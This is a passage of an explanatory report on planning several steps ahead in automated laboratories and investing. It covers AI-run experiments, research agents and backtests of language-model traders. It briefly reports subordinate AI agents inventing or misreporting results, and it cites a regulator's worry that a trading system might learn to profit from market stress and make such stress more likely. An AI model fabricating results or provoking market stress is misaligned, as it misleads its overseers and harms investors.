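Here *θ* is the unknown quantity, *ξ* is the experiment and *y* is its result, and all the probabilities take earlier results into account. The ratio compares how likely a result is for a particular value of *θ* with how likely it is overall. If the probability of each result is the same for every value of *θ*, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the experiment provides no information about *θ*.

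### The best next experiment and the best series

Suppose a sample has two hidden properties, A and B, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A chemist wants to know whether A and B differ, and she has enough material for two experiments. Each experiment can measure A exactly, measure B exactly, or test directly for a difference with 70% accuracy.

| Experiments | Information about whether A and B differ | Chance that her best guess is right |
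|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0 bits | 50% |
| Direct test once | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| Direct test twice | 0.22 bits | 70% |
| A, then B | 1 bit | 100% |

A greedy planner starts with the direct test because it yields 0.12 bits, while measuring A or B alone yields no information. That is still true of A and B at the second experiment, so the planner repeats the direct test and ends with 0.22 bits. A planner that considers pairs of experiments measures A first, even though that result alone yields no information about the question, and then measures B.

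The second direct test does not improve the chemist's guess. When the two tests agree, they are right 84% of the time, but 42% of the time they disagree and she has only a 50% chance of being right. Overall she is right 70% of the time, the same as after one test. She does learn which cases are doubtful, and that accounts for the extra 0.10 bits.

Greedy choice can fail badly here because the two measurements are worth more together than separately. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) explains that greedy choice is guaranteed at least about 63% of the best possible information gain when each experiment adds less the more the planner already knows. In the chemist's problem, which doesn't meet that condition, it achieves 22%.

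In other problems, greedy choice is perfect and a batch does poorly. Suppose a plastic breaks down somewhere between 100 and 260 °C, and each of the sixteen ten-degree bands in that range is equally likely. Each test heats a fresh piece and shows whether it survives. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the band in four tests, a gain of 4 bits. A chemist who has to choose all four temperatures in advance can only divide the range into five parts, and she learns about 2.3 bits on average. A planner therefore needs to know something about the problem before it can safely use a shortcut.

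### Why looking further ahead is costly

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. With ten candidate experiments and ten possible results for each, a planner has 100 branches to consider for one step, 10,000 for two and ten billion for five. For each branch, it has to work out what the results would show.

Even one step can be hard to evaluate. The formula's denominator is an average over every possible value of the unknown, and the planner must compute a new average for each simulated result. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that exact calculation is often impossible and that the usual estimates are biased and noisy. As in route planning, picking the highest of thousands of noisy estimates tends to select one that happens to be too high.

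*BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) offers an approximation that takes less computation and is still nonmyopic, meaning that it looks beyond the next experiment. The planner finds the best fixed batch for all the remaining experiments, runs one experiment from it, and uses the result to work out a new batch. This is receding-horizon planning applied to a laboratory. It gives the right answer in the chemist's problem, since the best batch of two is A and B. The value it calculates is a lower bound because it leaves out the benefit of changing the plan after later results.

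Another approach does most of the calculation in advance. Engineers simulate many series of experiments and train a neural network to choose the next experiment from the results so far. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) trains the network by reinforcement learning. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* rewards the network for the total information gained over the whole series, so it can learn to choose a first experiment whose benefit comes only later.

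These methods all depend on the model that predicts the results. Suppose the chemist's planner treats its measurements of A and B as exact, but each is right only 80% of the time. Its conclusion is right when both measurements are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time. The planner reports this conclusion as certain, even though a single direct test would be right slightly more often.

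Measuring A twice could expose the fault, because the two readings would disagree 32% of the time if their errors are independent. But the planner treats the first reading as exact, so it calculates that a second would add no information and never takes one. Looking further ahead would not help, because every simulated future contains the same false assumption.

### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

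Automated laboratories have shown that an AI model can use the results of one round of experiments to design the next. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to robots run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a round of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

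In six months the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 in the best published result. But the series had only six rounds, so the plan had few dependent steps, although each step tested a great many mixtures.

Each round included dozens of plates, so a design error on one plate left the rest of the round usable. Smith and colleagues found serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. One design overfilled the wells. In the other, GPT-5's code converted units incorrectly, which left only glucose and ribose in the wells. If the 480 plates had been consecutive steps and any error had ended the experiment, the same error rate would have left about a 13% chance of finishing.

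The study doesn't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's planning, because people made many other changes between rounds. After the first results, they reformulated several ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that reported the $698 record. Costs then fell sharply. A parallel search by people or a standard optimisation program, with the same improvements, would have helped separate these causes.

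The robots also searched under conditions that differed from the final test. They used small plates, but the $422 figure comes from tubes, where the mixtures get more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the cheapest in tubes made the least protein in plates. The researchers found it because they retested a varied selection in larger containers, not just the top plate result.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one reaction system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six reached levels visible with a standard laboratory stain. Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed work published up to August 2026 in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* and concluded that self-driving laboratories have shown that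 such work is feasible within limits, but not that they are reliable without supervision.

### When the system misreads a result

A laboratory can run every experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The best-known dispute about this concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and recorded how each product scattered X-rays. An algorithm then classified each synthesis as a success or a failure and adjusted the recipe after a failure. If it classified a failure as a success, the search for that compound would end.

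Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined these products and two more that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They argue that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position. X-ray patterns from the two kinds of compound can be almost identical, especially when the elements scatter X-rays to a similar degree.

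In *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and judged that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. The researchers concede the point about novelty but still disagree with Leeman and colleagues about what most of the products were. If specialists can disagree for years about the same X-ray patterns, an algorithm's analysis a few minutes after the measurement is a weak basis for choosing the next experiment.

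Conclusions that combine several pieces of evidence seem especially error-prone. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses existing datasets and runs no physical experiments. In a run of up to 12 hours, it repeatedly searches the literature, analyses data and proposes new questions, reading 1,500 papers and running 42,000 lines of code on average. A shared record passes the findings from one cycle to the next. The researchers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports, without showing them the code or papers behind each one.

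| Type of statement | Share that the scientists judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

If each synthesis needed one correct analysis and one correct literature finding, and the reasoning added no errors, about 70% of syntheses would be accurate. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the reasoning did add errors. But the evidence is weak, because the percentages imply that only 19 of the 102 statements were syntheses and that 11 of those were accurate, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

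Synthesis statements are also the most likely to suggest what to do next. If 57.9% of them are true, a follow-up project that relied on two would have about a one-in-three chance that both were true. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months' worth of their own research and that longer runs produced more valuable findings, but each finding still needs to be checked before anyone builds on it.

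In one of its successes, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and largely reproduced an unpublished human analysis, including the finding that the brain appeared to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out that the brain was making them from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. The right next step would have been an experiment that tracked the chemicals over time.

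### Giving up on the right idea

Long investigations also go wrong when an agent stops testing too early. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent breeds an imaginary organism with three sets of genes, measures the offspring and then must explain how inheritance works. Human participants scored higher than the models. The models often fixed on the first pattern they found and interpreted later results to fit it, a failure the researchers call *in-context locking*.

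More experiments did not reliably help. In the genetics laboratory, the researchers first required each agent to run 25 experiments, then let it decide when to stop in separate runs. Given that choice, DeepSeek-V3 cut its average number of tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher, so it had probably learned little from most of the extra work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points when it could choose, but Alibaba's Qwen3 lost more than six in another of the worlds.

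Scores also fell when the researchers raised the number of hidden rules in a third world from one to five. More rules require a longer investigation but also add more to get right, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone. Another language model graded the answers, and the five models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

Newer agents have shown a similar weakness in real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two machine-learning papers that no one outside the projects had read. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

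The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own initial ideas, but the agents went wrong when deciding what to do after the early results.

The first agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on one after five hours, having tested only that one. The second agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it set out to show that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

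A negative result from a small test is weak evidence that an idea is wrong. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and the test detects a real effect only 40% of the time but comes out negative for 95% of wrong ideas. After a negative result, the idea still has a 39% chance of being right. An agent that treats such results as proof and discards six ideas in a row may well throw away a good one.

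Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent made a different budgeting mistake. It spent most of the $3,000 comparing ideas, so it had little left when it began to test one properly. The money ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the mostly artificial ones in the original run, but its experiments were still too small.

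The study covers only two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. However, the AI reviewer built into the main runs never accepted a draft either, and raised many of the same objections. The agents had the feedback they needed to change direction, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, the models METR tested could write an evaluation, but not one that METR's researchers considered useful.

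### Wasted samples and lost months

In computer-based research, a poor choice mostly wastes time and money, because an agent can rerun the analysis on the same data. In a laboratory, a poor choice can also use up a sample that the laboratory may never be able to replace.

The chemist's problem shows how much the order of experiments can matter. With ten samples, a laboratory that used the 70% test every time would reach the right answer 90% of the time, and it would need 31 samples to reach 99%. A laboratory that measured A and B exactly would know the answer after two samples and have eight left for the next question.

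A bad sequence also wastes time. The last three rounds of the Ginkgo project took two months, or about three weeks each. A round based on a mistaken idea would have wasted those three weeks and its materials. In the largest of these rounds, the robots filled 128 plates. In research on crops or ageing, one round can take a year.

Running experiments faster shortens the wait for results but leaves more of them to check. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If people still have to verify the results, checking may take longer than the experiments.

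### Why a false finding is harder to notice than a crash

A false finding gives no obvious sign of error, unlike a vehicle's collision with a wall, which stops the vehicle and registers on its sensors. The instruments keep working, the next experiment produces data that look normal, and a researcher can usually explain a disappointing result without rejecting the earlier finding.

False findings are also common when most ideas are wrong. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which ten are right. Its test detects eight of the ten but also gives a positive result for 5% of the other 90, which is four or five ideas. More than a third of its positive results are false, even though the test is quite good. An automated laboratory that treats every positive result as settled will soon base some of its experiments on errors.

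Maximising information gain doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. If the planner assigns 99% probability to a finding, even a perfect retest yields at most 0.08 bits of expected information, and at 99.9% the limit falls to 0.01 bits. Almost any new experiment looks more informative, so the planner keeps choosing new experiments over retests. This is sensible if the confidence is justified, but if it comes from a faulty instrument or a wrong model, the planner has no reason to run the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

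People therefore have to require some checks in advance. In the Ginkgo project, the software that screened GPT-5's designs enforced a fixed layout. Each plate held 78 different mixtures with four copies of each, known amounts of the finished protein, and positive and negative controls. A *positive control* is a sample that should make protein, so if it makes none, the fault probably lies in the plate or the equipment. A *negative control* is a sample that should make none, so if it appears to make some, the measurement is picking up something else.

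In the first round, repeated copies of the same mixture often gave results that varied by more than 40%, so small differences between mixtures meant very little. After people improved the ingredients, the typical variation fell to 17%. Without the copies, GPT-5 could have based later rounds on random differences.

Replication also removes most chance findings. If the laboratory with 100 ideas repeats each positive result once, independently, it keeps six or seven of the ten correct ideas and has about a one-in-five chance of keeping any wrong ideas. On average, about 3% of the findings it keeps will be false. The repeats take 12 or 13 extra experiments, far fewer than a long series built on a false result would waste.

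This works only if the repeat can fail independently of the first experiment. If the A-Lab made a compound again and gave the new X-ray pattern to the same software, the software would probably produce the same identification, right or wrong. Leeman and colleagues recommend trying to explain the pattern with known compounds before claiming a new one, and they note that many chemical societies also require a separate measurement of a new material's composition. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had "no doubt" in 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better.

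AI systems can do some of this checking themselves. In the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the main agent delegated work to subordinate agents, and the researchers found five cases where a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. It was much worse at noticing that its own conclusion went beyond the evidence, an error that rerunning the same code would not have revealed.

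### Accidents

A physical accident is easier to notice than a false finding but can be impossible to reverse. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of how well AI models recognise and plan around laboratory hazards, describes these hazards as frequent, typically irreversible and often hard to see. A camera can easily miss transparent glassware, for example.

Language models also often failed to identify the hazards in laboratory scenarios on LabSafety Bench, a written test. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making self-driving laboratories safer, cites these results and argues that safety can't depend on the model alone. That seems right, but the test measures how well models answer questions about hazards, not how often an AI-run laboratory has an accident. The Ginkgo project provides little evidence about accidents either, because GPT-5 chose only the mixtures and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots'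 instructions.

Some dangers come from the order of the steps. Adding concentrated sulphuric acid slowly to water is routine, but pouring water into the acid can make it boil and spatter. A failed step can also make a later one dangerous. If a rinse leaves solvent in a flask, a later command to add a strong oxidiser may start a fire. Software that checks each command separately would approve that command, because it would be safe with a clean flask.

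Stopping is often a safe fallback in a laboratory. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the A-Lab halts and messages a graduate student, who can check the cameras from home. Powders in a crucible can usually wait until morning. But a reaction that gives off heat may need constant cooling, which has to continue even if the robot stops.

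## When does planning several periods ahead help an investor, and when does it hurt?

Planning several periods ahead helps an investor when today's trade affects the cost of later trades or whether they are possible. In a market with no trading costs, an investor could reverse yesterday's purchase at today's price and would seldom need a long plan. Planning ahead hurts when it relies on forecasts of distant returns that turn out to be wrong, because by then the investor has already paid to trade on them.

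### When one period is enough

In the late 1960s, the economists Jan Mossin, Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton worked out when an investor can safely ignore later periods. Their result assumes that trading is free, that past returns don't help predict later ones, and that the investor has no other income and no bills to pay along the way. It also assumes that she is as willing to gamble a given share of her savings, say 10%, when she is rich as when she is poor.

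Suppose she wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her final wealth, a goal that penalises large losses heavily. If her returns in three periods are *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, then

ln(final wealth) = ln(initial wealth) + ln(1 + *R*₁) + ln(1 + *R*₂) + ln(1 + *R*₃)

Her choice in each period affects only that period's term, so making the best choice one period at a time also gives the best total. For more or less cautious investors the terms multiply instead of adding up, but they can still treat each period separately if returns in different periods are independent. Merton's formula for the share of wealth to hold in a single risky asset is

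share = *m* / (*γσ*²)

Here *m* is the asset's expected yearly return above that of a safe asset, *σ* is its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns), and *γ* measures the investor's caution. With *m* at 5%, *σ* at 20% and *γ* at 3, she should hold 42% of her wealth in the asset. The formula doesn't include her horizon, so she should hold the same share whether she invests for one year or thirty.

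Real investors rarely meet all these conditions.

| What the classical result leaves out | Why later periods matter today |
|---|---|
| Trading costs | A purchase may need several periods to earn back the cost of buying and selling |
| Predictable returns | If gains tend to follow losses, shares are less risky over ten years than one year's volatility suggests |
| Future payments | A pension fund that owes money in 2045 can buy bonds that pay out in that year |
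| Assets that are hard to sell | An owner who needs cash in six months can't rely on selling a building by then |

### A trade that pays only over four months

Trading costs are the simplest case where planning ahead helps. Suppose a position costs 0.6% to enter and 0.6% to leave, and the investor expects it to gain 0.5% a month for four months. A planner with a one-month horizon rejects the trade because the 1.2% cost exceeds the 0.5% gain. Over four months, the expected gain is 2%, which leaves an expected profit of 0.8% after costs.

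If the expected gain instead halves each month, the four gains are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and 0.0625%. They add up to 0.94%, and the trade loses 0.26%. Holding longer would still lose money, because the total gain never exceeds 1%. For the trade to break even after four months, each month's gain has to be about two-thirds of the one before.

An investor who already owns the position should keep it, even with the halving forecast. She pays 0.6% whenever she sells, and until then she expects a small gain each month. The same forecast can therefore be a reason not to buy and a reason not to sell. A one-month planner misses this when it counts the cost of selling now but ignores the cost of selling later.

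Revising the plan each month limits the damage from a wrong forecast but can't recover the entry cost. The investor makes 0.8% if the four-month forecast is right, but loses 0.7% if the gain stops after the first month and she sells. To break even on average across these two outcomes, she needs the forecast to be right at least 47% of the time.

### Planning many trades and making one

Boyd and colleagues set out a general method in *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017). The planner chooses trades for the next *H* periods to maximise

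Σ (expected return − *γ* × risk − holding cost − trading cost)

The sum runs over the *H* periods, and each period's portfolio is the previous one plus the planned trades. This is receding-horizon planning, so the planner makes only the first period's trades. It plans the later ones only to avoid buying something now that would leave the portfolio badly placed in later periods.

Engineers can also require the plan to end in cash so that it includes the cost of selling, even though the investor doesn't intend to sell everything after *H* periods. Without this requirement, a four-month plan for the trade above would show a profit of 1.4% instead of 0.8%, and the trade with halving gains would look profitable.

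Planning several periods ahead helps most when forecasts for different periods conflict. For example, one signal may predict that a share will rise this week while a slower one predicts that it will fall over the next two months. If trading is cheap, the investor can buy now and sell next week. If trading is expensive, the investor should follow the slower signal from the start. Planning ahead also helps an investor who knows that risk will rise next month, because they can reduce their holdings gradually. An investor who plans only one period at a time would wait and then have to make larger, more expensive trades.

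Costs also depend on the portfolio's size, because a large order moves the price. In a simulation by Boyd and colleagues, restoring equal weights across several hundred US shares every day cost a $100 million portfolio 0.07% a year and a $10 billion portfolio 0.25%. With yearly adjustments, the costs fell to 0.01% and 0.04%.

They also compared one-day and two-day plans on share prices from 2012 to 2016, and the two-day planner earned substantially more for the same risk. But the researchers made the forecasts by adding random noise to the actual returns, and tomorrow's forecast was as accurate as today's. The comparison therefore shows how much a second day's forecast helps when it is as accurate as the first. They warn against taking the numbers too seriously, and note that prices rose throughout the test period.

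### Forecast errors and uneven losses

In practice, forecasts of returns are very poor, even for one period. With 20 years of data on a share whose annual volatility is 20%, the average yearly return has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A true average return of 6% could easily appear as 1% or 11%. Recording prices every minute instead of every month wouldn't help, because the precision depends on the number of years.

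An optimiser makes this worse because, as in experiment design, it tends to pick overestimated options. If ten shares all have a true return of 6% and independent errors of that size, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 13%. The optimiser then puts most of the money into a share that is no better than the others. A longer plan gives it more errors to choose from, since 20 shares over 12 months need 240 return forecasts instead of 20. Boyd and colleagues suggest planning trades for only a few dates, such as today, next week and next month, which needs fewer forecasts.

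In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested how much estimation error matters by comparing 14 ways of choosing a portfolio with simply dividing the money equally. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 was consistently better than equal division. The researchers estimated that the standard optimisation method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Optimisation can still be useful, since costs and risks are easier to estimate than returns, but a complicated plan should at least have to beat an equal split.

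Mistakes in estimating returns matter more because losses and gains don't cancel. A portfolio that loses 50% needs a gain of 100% to recover, and one that gains 50% and then loses 50% is down 25%. If an investor holds *k* times her wealth in a risky asset, borrowing the extra money at the safe interest rate, her wealth grows faster than the safe rate by roughly

*km* − *k*²*σ*²/2

With *m* at 5% and *σ* at 20%, this is 3% a year without borrowing. If she borrows to invest twice her wealth in the same asset, it falls to 2%, and at three times her wealth it is −3%.

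Growth is highest when *k* equals *m*/*σ*², which is 1.25 here. If the investor believes that *m* is 10%, twice its true value of 5%, she will use the formula and invest 2.5 times her wealth. She then takes much more risk than she meant to, and her extra growth is zero.

### How language-model traders have performed

Developers have often reported that their language-model traders beat the market, usually after tests on a few shares over a few months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, repeated some of these tests. One agent, FinMem, had reportedly gained 62% trading Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, when holding them lost 20%. In the repeat, FinMem gained 5% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. When it traded Netflix, Amazon or Microsoft shares with GPT-4o, it did worse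 than holding them.

The researchers then built FINSABER, a test that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. In one version, they repeatedly picked five stocks at random from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Holding the shares earned an average of 6.7% a year. A second agent, FinAgent, earned 4.5%, and FinMem lost 0.1%.

On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14% a year, compared with 10% from holding them. But its average Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the safe rate by volatility, was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding. Neither agent showed statistically significant *alpha*, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. Both agents were too cautious in years when the market rose by at least 20% and too aggressive in years when it fell by that much.

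Those agents ran on models from 2024. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on 20 large US shares from March to June 2025. An equal investment in all 20 returned 0.4%. The best model returned 2.5%, GPT-5 returned 0.3% and the worst lost 2.8%. Eight of the 13 models earned more than the equal investment, and all 13 had smaller falls along the way, although the paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to beat it. The results leave out trading costs, which could remove much of a two-point lead for an agent that trades daily.

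The ranking also depended heavily on the dates. All the agents did worse than the equal investment between January and April 2025, when prices fell, but better between May and August, when prices rose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the first period to first in the second.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six newer models in 91 runs that included trading costs. Every five trading days, the agents received prices and recent news and chose from 56 large US shares. The table shows average returns from runs that hid the companies' names and the dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only one such run in each period.

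| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal investment in the 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held more than half their money in cash. The 2020 figure for the equal investment is misleadingly high because the 56 companies have since become or stayed large. None of the 91 runs had significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Replacing each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry gave about the same results.

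During the 2020 crash, these agents replanned weekly in response to new observations, but they sold shares after prices had fallen and bought them back after prices had risen. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February, 14% when it reached its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

The six models Wang tested are small and mid-sized, so the most capable models might do better. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that Claude Opus 5.5 came first on their quantitative-trading tasks, but nearly every model scored zero on their finance tasks. Their benchmark measures success at difficult professional tasks, not investment returns. The trading tests, by contrast, measure results over many periods, but they don't show how far ahead a model planned. An agent that decides each week based on current prices and news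 may have no plan beyond that week.

### When the model remembers the test

A *backtest* runs a trading strategy on past prices. It is fair only if the strategy has no information from after each decision, but a language model's training data may cover the whole period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For dates after its training data ended, the link between its guesses and the actual movements was much weaker and might have been due to chance.

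Even a faint memory can leak enough information into a backtest to produce misleadingly high returns. The artificial forecasts that Boyd and colleagues used got the direction right only about 54% of the time, yet the one-day simulation based on them earned 18.5% a year above the safe rate, with a volatility of 10%. Those were daily forecasts for hundreds of shares, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

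Hiding names and dates makes it harder for a model to recognise the period. Testing only on dates after the training data ends is safer but leaves a short test period. As Li and colleagues point out, leaked information should help the agent, so possible leakage casts doubt on good results but not on poor ones.

Matching headlines to prices by date, as many backtests do, can leak future news. A rule could trade at the 16:00 closing price on a headline published at 16:05. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when it could trade only at the next opening price after publication.

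### Why a few months of live trading prove little

Live trading avoids these leaks because the prices don't exist yet when the model is trained. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models for 50 days on shares and on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in the other, and a high score on a general chatbot ranking did not predict good trading.

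Such results can't separate skill from luck. Nobody can rerun the same days, and *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that a model's trades can differ drastically between runs even with settings meant to remove randomness. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

A longer record makes the estimate of alpha more precise, but very slowly. In Wang's test, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points for a run of about a year, and this error shrinks with the square root of the record's length. An agent that truly beat the market by 3% a year would need about 23 years to show it at the usual level of significance, and by then its developers would have replaced the model many times.

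Testing many agents at once creates another problem, because some will succeed by chance. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrency tokens for three weeks. If each had an even chance of beating the market in a given week, about 438 would be expected to beat it three weeks in a row by chance alone. Publishing only those accounts would make the system look excellent, but the group as a whole showed no ability to predict prices. Agents on a second system, which ran from June to August 2026 mostly with simulated money, lost money overall and did worse than the study's benchmark for retail traders.

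### When an investment loss becomes a safety problem

A loss is an ordinary failure if the investor can afford it and wait for a recovery, but it becomes harmful when it takes money that someone needs to live on. Suppose a retired person's savings fall from $500,000 to $250,000 and she withdraws $25,000 for the year's expenses. The remaining $225,000 would have to grow by 122% to reach $500,000 again, compared with 100% for a younger worker who had the same loss but withdrew nothing.

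Borrowing can ruin a plan even when its long-term forecast is right. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, and the lender requires her stake to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If prices fall by 10%, her stake is $60 out of $360, or 17%, and she has to sell $60 of shares to get back to 20%. If prices then return to where they started, she has $93. Without the forced sale, she would have had her $100 back. A fall of 25% would have wiped out her stake.

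By September 2022, many UK pension funds had borrowed to hold more government bonds, which matched the pensions they would owe decades later. When bond prices fell sharply that month, the funds had to provide more collateral within days. They sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of them. The long-term plan was sound for many of the funds, since higher interest rates also reduced the present cost of future pensions, but it left them without enough cash to meet the sudden demands for collateral.

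The same forced selling can spread when many firms use similar AI systems. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could lead firms to make similar trades. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025 and added that a system might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make such stress more likely.

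Wang's results give some support to the worry that agents will behave alike. The five models that traded regularly came from three companies, and all of them preferred shares with favourable news, although the news did not predict the next week's returns. The agents also cut their shareholdings sharply during the 2020 crash. Their sales had no effect on prices in a backtest, but if such agents controlled a large part of the market, sales by some would lower prices and could prompt others to sell. How likely this is depends on how much money the agents manage and how much their owners' instructions differ.

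A trading system can also fail much faster than market trends develop. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. The system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

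Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the faulty code too. The company survived only with emergency funding, and a rival soon took it over. The failure was in execution, not forecasting. An automated system can make many irreversible trades before people find out what is wrong, and a hurried correction can cause more.

### Which rules apply

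A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators prepare for faster AI-driven trading by reviewing such pauses and the rules on collateral for borrowing.

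These controls work with any kind of planner, but they mainly catch sudden or unusually large errors. They would not stop an agent from buying the four-month position on a bad forecast, because each order would be a normal size and the loss would build up slowly. Finding such an error requires checking the model and its forecasts, which banks call *model risk management*.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk management guidance that US banks had relied on since 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the old guidance SR 11-7 and, according to American Banker, calls the new guidance SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models used to detect money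 laundering.

The guidance described in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, test and monitor models, including those they buy from other companies. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and changing quickly, so it covers a statistical model that forecasts returns but not a language-model agent that trades on those forecasts.

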